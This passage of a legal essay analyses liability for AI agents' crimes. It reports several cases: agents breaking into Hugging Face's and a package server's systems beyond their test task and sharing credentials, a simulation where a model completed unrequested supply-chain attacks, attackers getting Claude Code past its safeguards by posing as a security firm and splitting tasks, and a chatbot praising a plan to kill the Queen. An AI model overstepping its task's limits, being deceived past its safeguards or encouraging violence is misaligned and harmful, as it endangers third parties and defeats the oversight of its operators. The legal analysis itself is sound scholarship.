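Agents raise the same difficulty when they exceed a criminal order. Suppose the payroll agent finds its login blocked and blackmails the clerk. Krook, relying on the older decision *Chan Wing-siu*, writes that the user is responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intent. Many American courts still hold accomplices liable for the natural and probable consequences of the crime they helped with. This rule probably should not apply to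 a user whose only partner is software, but a prosecutor would probably try it.

### GTG-1002: humans directing agents

The best-documented case of criminals using agents is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* calls the attackers GTG-1002. According to MITRE, they were probably linked to China, and in September 2025 they used agents running on Claude Code against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. A few of the attacks succeeded.

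The attackers got past the model's safeguards partly by lying to it. They divided the operation into separate tasks and gave the agents false roles. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, they posed as a cybersecurity firm testing its defences.

AI News reports that the agents carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work on their own and that humans stepped in at only four to six decision points in each campaign. That division of work matters a great deal to people defending a network but would matter little at a trial, because a person who plans a burglary and sends a machine to carry it out is still the burglar, even if the machine does nine tenths of the work. A prosecutor would be more interested in the human interventions, because each may show that a person knew what the agents had done so far and wanted them to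 continue.

If Claude had been a human contractor, the false story would have made it a traditional innocent agent, misled about permission as Cogan was about consent. A court would not need to work out what Claude believed. The lie is evidence against the people who told it, because someone who really had permission to test a network would have no reason to invent it. Liability is therefore fairly clear in this case, although arresting the operators of a state-backed group abroad is a separate problem.

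### Helping with a crime that never happens

Someone who helps with a planned crime normally becomes an accomplice only when the crime is committed. If the man in the payroll case changes his mind and never starts the agent, the friend who lent him an account is not an accomplice to theft, because there was no theft.

England dealt with this in Part 2 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, which created three offences. Each requires an act that is capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, but they differ in the state of mind:

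- **Section 44:** the helper intends to encourage or assist the crime.
- **Section 45:** the helper believes that someone will commit the crime and that his own act will encourage or assist it.
- **Section 46:** the helper believes that someone will commit one or more of several crimes, but does not know which.

Under all three, the helper can be guilty even if nobody goes on to commit the crime. The friend commits an offence when he hands over the account details for the theft, even if the agent refuses the task or the operator shuts it down at 12:03. Krook says that helpers escape liability if the user gives up, unless they encouraged him. He cites a 2006 Law Commission report, but it described the old law in order to recommend changing it, and Parliament passed the Act the following year.

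American states that follow the Model Penal Code cover some of these cases through the law of attempt. Under section 5.01, a person who does something designed to help another commit a crime can be guilty of attempting that crime, even if the other person never tries to commit it.

The English offences might also reach someone who helps an agent that has no criminal user behind it. Section 47 lets a prosecutor rely on the helper's own state of mind, by showing that he would have been at fault had he done the act himself. Parliament presumably had human dupes in mind, and a court would first have to decide whether anything software does can amount to the act of committing an offence. But the Act comes closer to covering this helper than ordinary complicity does, because it does not require a guilty perpetrator.

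### Agents that plan together

The seven hundred agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved much like conspirators, sharing credentials and assigning each other work. They were not a conspiracy in law, because AI agents are not legal persons. The main US federal statute applies only where "two or more persons" conspire, and the English one only where a person agrees with "any other person or persons".

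One human working with AI agents isn't enough for a conspiracy either. Federal courts hold that a suspect who agreed only with an undercover informant has not conspired, because the informant never intended to commit the crime. But the Model Penal Code and many states allow the conviction of a suspect who merely thought he had a partner. Suppose a man believes he is plotting with a gang, but his only contact is an AI agent that writes like a person. He is as committed to the crime as someone deceived by an informant, but an informant is a person, and the Code's definition requires an agreement with a person.

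Leaving agents out of conspiracy law makes some sense, because a conspiracy charge is meant partly to deter people from joining, and it is hard to see how it would deter an agent. But the law also punishes conspiracy because people in groups encourage one another and because the plan can survive one member changing their mind. Both dangers were present in the Hugging Face attack, which continued even though at least one agent had stayed out of it.

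People who share an agent can still conspire with each other. Krook cites *R v Jackson* (1985), in which several men agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if he was convicted of burglary, hoping that he would get a lighter sentence. Their agreement was a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice, even though the plan depended on a conviction that might never happen. Two people who agree to use an agent to steal a payroll have likewise conspired under English law, even if they haven't yet given the agent any instructions.

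In federal court, under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), each conspirator is liable not only for the agreement but also for the foreseeable crimes that another commits in carrying out the plan. If one conspirator runs the agent and another only pays for it, the one who pays would probably be liable for foreseeable crimes that the other commits through the agent.

### People hired for harmless-looking errands

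In Krook's main example, a user bypasses an agent's safeguards and has it plan a terrorist attack. The agent divides the preparations into five legal errands for hired people, such as renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event. A worker who takes only one errand cannot see the plan, although the hiring platform might notice the combination. The worker is an innocent agent in the traditional sense, and the user is the perpetrator, acting through both software and people.

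The worker loses this protection as he learns more about the crime, even if he doesn't know every detail. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a man guided a terrorist group's car to a pub without knowing whether the attackers would use guns or bombs. He was guilty of helping with the bombing because it was among the crimes he expected. A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may be wilfully blind, like the owner who switched off his payroll summary. In federal court, a driver who learns on the way to the bank that his passenger plans to rob it is an accomplice only if he also had a realistic chance to withdraw.

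The agent's messages to the worker will often be the only evidence of what he knew. They may also help identify the person responsible for the plan. Krook imagines an agent telling a worker that its user asked for one thing but it has decided to request another. If nobody can find the user or his instructions, such a message may be the best available evidence that the user did not order the crime, though an agent's account of its instructions can be wrong.

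A helper who knows the plan is harder to deal with when there is no criminal for him to help. In the earlier example, the owner wanted only lower payroll costs and knows nothing of the theft. Suppose his agent pays a man to rent it a telephone number and explains that it will use the number to deceive a clerk. The man would commit fraud if he made the call himself, but he only rents out the number. The owner has committed no crime and the agent cannot commit one, so the man is in much the same position as the bus conductor, even though he knows what he is helping with. It would also be a stretch to say that he acted through the agent, because he did not set it to work.

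A prosecutor in England could try charging the man under section 45, and a federal prosecutor could argue that he helped cause the call. Either approach might fail. The gap is narrow, but Krook overlooks it because he treats a hired person's liability as depending only on what that person knew.

### Counting the gaps

Krook tries to measure the wider gap by counting. He takes five scenarios and considers four actors in each, which gives twenty combinations. By his count, one gives clear liability, ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine give no liability. His findings are roughly as follows:

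| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent turns a lawful request into a crime | No | No | No | Depends |
| User orders the crime | Yes | No | Possibly | Depends |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends |
| Several users instruct the agent | Depends | No | Unlikely | Depends |
| Agents instruct other agents | Depends | No | Very unlikely | Depends |

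The totals add up if "unlikely" counts as depending on the actor's mental state and "very unlikely" counts as no liability. In five of the nine combinations without liability, the actor is the agent, which no court could convict in any scenario. This is hardly a gap in liability when a person is liable for the same crime. Excluding the agent leaves fifteen combinations, four of which give no liability.

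One of those four combinations involves a user whom nobody can identify. In Krook's scenario, this user prompts the agent to commit a crime, but Krook marks him as not liable because nobody can show who he is or what he intended. Existing law covers his conduct whether or not anyone can identify him. The missing evidence is a serious problem for the police, but a new offence would not supply it. The combination therefore belongs with those that depend on intent, which leaves three without liability.

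In another combination, the user orders a bank robbery, and Krook thinks the developer may be guilty through criminal negligence if it foresaw such crimes and installed no safeguards. But robbery requires intent. The definition of criminal negligence that he quotes comes from *R v Bateman* (1925), a manslaughter case about a doctor, and English law has no general crime of causing a robbery by carelessness. If the robbers take the money and nobody dies, the developer's negligence is not a crime, and the number of combinations without liability returns to four.

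The count gives every combination equal weight. Users who deliberately order crimes may be far more common than chains of agents that commit them by accident, so one clear result in twenty is weak evidence of how often a crime would go unpunished.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

A developer helps every user, honest or not, so its liability as an accomplice depends mainly on what its staff knew and wanted. Florida is investigating whether OpenAI was an accomplice to murder.

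On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner with the murders, but he has not yet stood trial. WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026) describes chat logs obtained by a local television station. ChatGPT reportedly told Ikner when the student union would be busiest and, three minutes before he allegedly opened fire, how to operate part of his shotgun. Hours earlier, he had asked whether courts convict most school shooters. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says Ikner also asked for advice on which gun and ammunition to use, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

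Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI on 21 April 2026. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) bases the investigation on Florida law, which treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it if someone commits or attempts the crime. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reported that he was considering charges against the corporation.

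This case has an alleged human perpetrator, unlike a run that no person steered toward harm. The help is also fairly specific, if the logs are accurate. The difficulty is that Florida's standard jury instruction on accomplices requires a conscious intent that the crime take place, so the prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI had that intent.

Uthmeier's comparison with a person does not remove this difficulty. A receptionist who told a caller when the student union was busiest would not be a murderer. Someone who read all of Ikner's questions together on the morning of the shooting might well have understood what they meant, and it would look much worse if that person kept answering. But ChatGPT is not a person, and nothing public suggests that any employee was reading the questions.

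The subpoenas suggest that prosecutors are looking for evidence of what people at OpenAI knew. They cover the company's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also cover organisational charts for three dates and a list of everyone who works on ChatGPT. These records could show who was responsible for dealing with threats and what the company thought the risks were. The published list of requests does not include records of who, if anyone, saw Ikner's conversations, which is the evidence an accomplice charge would need most.

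Before the criminal investigation began, WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* reported that OpenAI said it had found Ikner's account and told the police. OpenAI defends itself more fully in civil suits over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company also says chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. Lack of knowledge would be a good defence to an accomplice charge. The point about factual information is weaker, since a lookout who truthfully reports that the street is empty is still an accomplice if he knows about the robbery.

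As of 1 December 2026, there were no reports that Florida had charged OpenAI. Lawyers argued that day over Ikner's defence's request for evidence from the investigation, according to WTXL's *HAPPENING NOW: Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. His trial is due to begin on 8 June 2027. Having an accomplice would not reduce Ikner's guilt, but the state is seeking the death penalty, and the chatbot's role could affect his sentence.

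Uthmeier has also filed a civil suit against OpenAI, in which he now seeks to stop some of its development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). He wants new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU, 2026, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*). He would have less need for new penalties if Florida's existing law clearly covered OpenAI.

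### How much a company has to know

The US Supreme Court considered when an ordinary service becomes assistance in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew the group used their sites but did too little to remove it.

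The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Liability required conscious and culpable participation in the attack itself, but the companies had treated the group much like any other user. The judges also thought that courts should weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant who knew little about the particular crime must have given more direct help. This was a civil case, but the Court borrowed heavily from criminal law. In 2025 it used similar reasoning to reject Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales, although the makers allegedly knew that some dealers were supplying traffickers.

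Twitter allegedly knew that terrorists were among its users, whereas nothing public shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about Ikner, which helps OpenAI. The link to the attack is worse for OpenAI, because ChatGPT allegedly answered the gunman's questions minutes before he fired, while the family in *Taamneh* could not connect the nightclub attack to any particular use of Twitter. The Court also left room for liability where a supplier provides something unusually dangerous or does so in an unusual way. It cited a 1943 case about a drug company that had mailed a country doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. Florida could argue that advice tailored to one user is more like the morphine shipments than like a website open to everyone, although the drug company knew what it was sending and to whom.

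Encouragement raises the same problem as information. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin. "I'm impressed," it replied. It called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise", and reassured him when he doubted he could do it. On Christmas Day police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a crossbow. (Krook places the arrest at Buckingham Palace.) He pleaded guilty to offences including one under the Treason Act 1842, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

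A human friend who had sent those messages and meant them would probably have been guilty of encouraging him, since even saying "oh goody" can be enough. Krook reports that the judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for the crime, but did not focus on the liability of the company behind the chatbot. That is unsurprising, because a case against the company would have required that someone there knew of the plan and intended to encourage it.

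A developer could become an accomplice if its staff learned of a particular crime and went on helping. Krook discusses *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), in which a car's owner sat beside the driver and let her speed. The court held that he could be guilty of aiding her because he could have stopped her. Krook objects that a developer is not in the passenger seat when someone uses its model. That is true of a model the user has downloaded, but much less so of an agent running on the developer's own servers, where staff may be able to watch each step and halt the run.

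Suppose an employee reads the payroll agent's log at 12:20, recognises the theft and leaves the agent running because the customer pays well. In England, the Coal Board case suggests that indifference to the theft would be no defence, though a court would still have to attribute the employee's knowledge to the company. Under the Model Penal Code, the prosecutor would have to prove that the employee had a purpose to help with the theft, which is much harder if he wanted only the fee. If he left the agent running for an hour to trace the thief, he would not have that purpose, and the Serious Crime Act has a defence for people who acted reasonably.

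The law therefore gives companies an incentive not to read suspicious logs, because reading them makes a company more likely to acquire the knowledge that complicity requires. The doctrine of wilful blindness weakens this incentive, but only where someone already suspects a particular crime. Noticing a danger also does not automatically make a company complicit. WLRN describes an attack in British Columbia in which an 18-year-old killed eight people at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT months earlier but had not told the authorities. Closing the account withdrew help, and a failure to warn is rarely complicity unless the law imposes a duty to act.

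In November 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", as NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* reports. She announced no charges and did not name the other companies. If nobody told the agents to enter the banks, Florida's theory would not help her, because the companies would have had no human perpetrator to assist. She would have to show that the companies themselves had committed an offence.

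## Holding a company liable when nobody intended the harm

Lawyers disagree about whether a company commits any existing offence when its agents break into somebody's computers without being told to. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face breach would make them read like an indictment with a confession in it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both Ohm and Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section. Bailey would not bring a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

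Ohm and Bailey may not disagree about the law. Ohm's comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but a criminal court cannot treat an agent as an employee, which causes most of the difficulty in charging a company.

### What the CFAA punishes

The CFAA, section 1030 of title 18 of the United States Code, protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers nearly everything connected to the internet. Four of its offences matter most for AI agents:

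| Offence | Conduct | State of mind about the result | Longest sentence for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or going beyond it, and obtaining information | None required | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program, code or command | Intends to cause damage | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | Reckless about causing damage | 5 years |
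| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | None required, but the access must cause both damage and loss | 1 year |

"Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Courts have disagreed about whether copying data counts as damage, so the theft of Hugging Face's source code fits (a)(2) better than (a)(5). "Loss" is wider and includes the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion. The five-year and ten-year prison terms for damage apply only if the offence caused one of several listed harms, such as $5,000 of loss within a year.

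Section 1030(b) punishes attempts and conspiracies under the same penalty scale as completed offences. An attempt qualifies if the completed offence would have caused one of the listed harms. A user who sends an agent to wipe a firm's server can therefore face a long sentence even if the operator's monitoring stops the agent at the login page. But an attempt still requires that someone intended the intrusion.

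Section 1030(g) lets a victim of a violation sue for compensation and an injunction. It also rules out any claim under the Act "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". A developer would argue that this bars a complaint about a badly trained agent. Hugging Face could reply that its complaint was about how OpenAI ran a test, which has little to do with design. It would still have to prove a violation.

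### Reckless damage still requires intentional access

An article on Mondaq (2026) argues that (a)(5)(B) may already cover the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told highly capable models to exploit software flaws, turned off some of their safeguards and left them a restricted connection to the outside. A prosecutor could call this conscious disregard of a known risk.

That is a plausible account of recklessness, but under (a)(5)(B) recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must be intentional. A man who breaks into a greenhouse to get out of the rain and tramples the seedlings without caring fits this pattern, but one whose van rolls through the greenhouse wall does not, however carelessly he parked it, because he never meant to enter.

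The article relies on two cases in which the defendant intended the access but not the damage. Robert Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, though he did not mean it to do the damage it did. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had unintended effects on a car, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose. These cases are less help against OpenAI, which says it did not expect the access.

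The Act's history supports the same conclusion. In 1986 Congress changed the required state of mind for (a)(2) from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and a Senate committee explained that it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access. Johnson reports that, under the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised.

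Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that a court might apply wilful blindness to an organisation that deploys very capable agents and deliberately avoids learning how they complete their tasks. Wilful blindness could establish knowledge, but (a)(5)(B) requires intention. The prosecutor would also need to show that someone believed the agents were probably entering other people's computers and took steps to avoid confirming it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after an alert about OpenAI's own package server. That may have been careless, but it doesn't show that they suspected an attack on an outside company.

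A prosecutor would have a better case if someone had told the company what its agent was doing. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued over a browser agent that shopped through its customers' accounts. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had expressly told Perplexity to stop. A federal court granted a preliminary injunction, though by July 2026 it was on hold while Perplexity appealed. Alston & Bird notes that the court focused on the access after that warning rather than on whether a person had directed each visit. The same reasoning could apply to an operator that learns from an alert that its agents are inside a stranger's server and leaves them there. OpenAI's shutdown began on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, so a prosecutor making this argument would need evidence that someone at OpenAI knew earlier.

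Former prosecutors disagree about how far existing law goes. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Michael Zweiback, who once led a federal cybercrime unit in Los Angeles, says the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes. That approach would exclude every incident the AI companies have disclosed as a testing accident. An executive order of June 2026 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases where someone uses AI to break into computers, but an order cannot change what the CFAA requires them to prove.

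### Why an agent does not count as an employee

US federal courts hold a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted that a company can be convicted for its employees' acts in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), when it upheld a railway's conviction for paying illegal rebates on shipments of sugar.

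A company can be convicted of a crime that it told its employees not to commit. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the purchasing agent of a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not help fund an association promoting the city for conventions. The appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction even though the agent's superiors said they had told him not to do this and it was against company policy.

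If AI agents counted as employees, OpenAI would face a serious risk of liability. Its agents were working on a task it had given them, and its instruction to attack only the test target would not protect it, just as Hilton's policy did not protect Hilton. But the doctrine attributes the acts and intentions of people to a company. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

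Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) says that treating an AI agent as a tool counts against companies, since the owner of a tool cannot claim that it acted on its own. This is right in contract law, where a company has to pay for an agent's mistaken order, and often in negligence. In criminal law, the same treatment can protect a company from conviction for an agent's break-in, because a tool has no guilty mind to attribute to its owner.

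Prosecutors sometimes try to prove what a company knew by combining what its employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports that the law required. The appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. At an AI company, one engineer may know that the safeguards are off, a second that agents have broken into the package server, and a third that many of the tasks are impossible. Together they may know enough for a jury to find that the risk was obvious. But if none of them knew that the agents were entering another company's computers, combining their knowledge cannot show that the company knew it. Some courts are wary of combining employees' knowledge at all. In a 2010 civil fraud case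 against the contractor SAIC, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected it as a way to prove a guilty state of mind.

There is a good argument for changing the rule, because a company that replaces its purchasing staff with agents keeps the benefit of their work but loses much of its exposure to prosecution, even if the agents make the same threats. However, a court can ask what a human employee intended, and an employer can train, supervise and dismiss that person. For an agent, the court would have only its behaviour and its written reasoning. If those were enough to prove intent, treating agents as employees could make a company guilty of an intentional crime even though it had taken every reasonable precaution. A legislature might accept that result, but it should do so explicitly, rather than by stretching the definition of "employee".

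### How each incident affects the next

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and cybersecurity, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its agents might behave this way. Anthropic, Meta and Google have already disclosed break-ins during testing, according to the Los Angeles Times. Dickinson Wright adds that independent researchers have connected OpenAI's agents to a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, which OpenAI says it is investigating.

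The law of dog bites has long worked similarly. Under the traditional rule, an owner is automatically liable for a bite if he knew the dog was dangerous, and the usual proof is an earlier bite. Alston & Bird likewise assumes no earlier similar incident in its most favourable scenario for companies, in which the agent does something nobody could have anticipated.

A company can also learn of the danger from a test. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on a simulation it ran with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the agent completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. Supply-chain attacks reach their victims through software the victims rely on.

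Suppose, for illustration, that an operator connected similar agents to real systems under the same conditions, and that each run had the same independent chance of an attack. The chance of at least one attack in ten runs would be 1 − 0.708¹⁰, or about 97%, for the newer model and about 48% for the older one. An operator who launched a few dozen runs of the newer model could be practically certain that some of them would attack a stranger. The Model Penal Code defines knowledge of a result as awareness that one's conduct is practically certain to cause it.

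This makes Kajunju's argument stronger than it first appears, but a simulated rate without filters is a poor predictor of the rate with filters on. A company can also know that an attack will happen somewhere in a large number of runs without knowing about a particular attack. A firm that digs a long railway tunnel can be practically certain that some worker will be injured, but nobody says that it knowingly injured him. The argument is even harder to make under the CFAA, because a company that knew an intrusion would happen did not necessarily intend it.

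The test result is much better evidence of recklessness or negligence. A developer that has read it cannot easily call a similar attack unforeseeable. A company could avoid liability for recklessness, but not for negligence, by never running the test. A finding from an outside institute makes it harder for a company to claim that it didn't know of the risk or couldn't have foreseen it. The finding may even count against rival developers, because their lawyers will have trouble arguing that only OpenAI's models could behave this way.

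### Suing for carelessness

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, set out these elements at a panel that Keith (2026) describes in *Panel*. The claimant does not have to show that OpenAI wanted or knew about the break-in.

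In the Hugging Face breach, the failure to take precautions looks like the easiest part to argue. OpenAI discovered on 4 July that agents had broken into the package server and resumed the test three days later with a new server. A claimant would say a reasonable operator would have kept the agents off any shared server until it understood how they had got in. OpenAI could answer that it had rebuilt the server and removed the agents' notes, and that nobody had yet seen agents attack an outside company on this scale. A jury would have to judge what seemed reasonable on 7 July, before anyone knew the result.

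American courts often use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the earlier payroll example, one run in a hundred caused a loss of £1 million, so the average harm was £10,000 a run. Under Hand's formula, an operator would be negligent if it left out a £5,000 check that prevented the harm. But the operator had no financial reason to buy that check when victims had only a 30% chance of winning in court. The law therefore requires more care than it gives operators a financial reason to take, because many victims never find out who harmed them.

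Injury is harder to establish for a company like Hugging Face, because courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty, since they had no contract covering the test and courts sometimes hesitate to make one company protect a stranger from a new kind of harm. Kajunju's point about foreseeability is more useful here than in criminal law, because foreseeability helps a court decide whether a duty existed and what care it required.

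A company that runs somebody else's agent may have accepted responsibility for the agent's mistakes by contract. According to Dickinson Wright, one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by its AI. Such a term can determine which of the two companies bears the cost, but it cannot stop an injured stranger from suing the provider, because the stranger never agreed to it.

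### Treating an agent as a defective product

Product liability lets an injured person sue over a defective product, often without proving that the manufacturer was careless. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. For a design defect, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For an AI agent, the alternative might be a version that asked for approval before using credentials it had found.

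Courts have begun to apply these rules to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a boy who had killed himself after long conversations with a companion chatbot sued the company behind it. A federal court in Florida found her product liability claims legally possible and let them continue, but it did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

Product liability is a poor fit for the Hugging Face breach. It usually requires a sale or other commercial supply, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. It also mainly covers injury to people and damage to property. Product liability would fit much better if a customer's shopping agent drained a stranger's account or deleted her files, although the lost money might still count as a purely financial loss.

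The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI systems, unless it is free and open-source and is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm which that behaviour causes.

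For the harms that the Directive covers, a company therefore cannot defend itself by saying that nobody foresaw what an agent would do. But only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. A company whose servers an agent attacks cannot claim, and neither can anyone whose loss is purely financial. Nobody can claim if the agent stops before it causes damage.

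### LASST v. OpenAI

The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group that the agents had not attacked. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. According to the California Political Review, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that somebody had to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action.

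The suit relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's hacking law. In the passages that Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes, LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed, or "cause[d] to be accessed", Hugging Face's systems. This wording helps LASST because section 502 requires knowledge, which wilful blindness can replace, whereas the CFAA requires intentional access. The wording also covers causing access, and a company that launches an agent more obviously causes access than carries it out.

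Still, LASST has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports two versions of the claim. In the first, the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face. In the second, OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. The first version makes Ohm's substitution, and a court would have to accept that software can know something and that its knowledge belongs to the company. The second is more conventional but requires evidence about those employees or officers. LASST says OpenAI knew about its agents' behaviour before the breach, and its best evidence is probably the intrusion into the package server. This shows that OpenAI knew of a danger, but the claim probably depends on whether it also shows that OpenAI knew the agents would enter somebody else's computers.

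LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, California's ban on the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI is responsible because it both developed and deployed the AI. But a company that denies knowledge is arguing that the claimant has failed to prove part of her case, which is different from the autonomy defence. The section leaves other defences open, including evidence about foreseeability and causation. It also concerns AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and these agents harmed Hugging Face much more directly than they harmed LASST.

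It is also unclear whether LASST can sue. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue, and LASST is neither. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants challenge unlawful or unfair business practices that caused them to lose money or property. LASST claims that it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the breach, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

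This theory has some support in California case law. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals outside its network. The state's Supreme Court held that the lost time could be enough to give the association standing to sue, provided that the time was not spent on the lawsuit. OpenAI can argue that warning people about dangerous AI is LASST's normal work, so the breach did not divert it from anything else. LASST would have to show which other projects it gave up.

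Private claimants cannot recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST is asking for an injunction that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers, or causing others to access them, without authorisation, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. The ban on knowing access might change very little, because OpenAI maintains that it never knowingly did this. An order about how OpenAI tests its agents would matter more. In its complaint, LASST criticises OpenAI for disabling safeguards and for giving agents tasks that they could not solve as intended, and a court could forbid either practice without deciding what anyone knew. It might do so under the "unfair" part of the law, which does not depend on section 502, though California's courts have never agreed on a single test for unfairness.

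OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI also points to the technical report it published, its slower pace of development and a model it held back for not meeting its safety standards. None of this rebuts the claim about July, but it could weaken the case for an injunction, which is meant to prevent future wrongs. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI was still contesting the suit, and no court had settled whether LASST may bring it. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the nonprofits sued those companies in the same court three days later to halt advanced AI development.

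### Florida's civil suit

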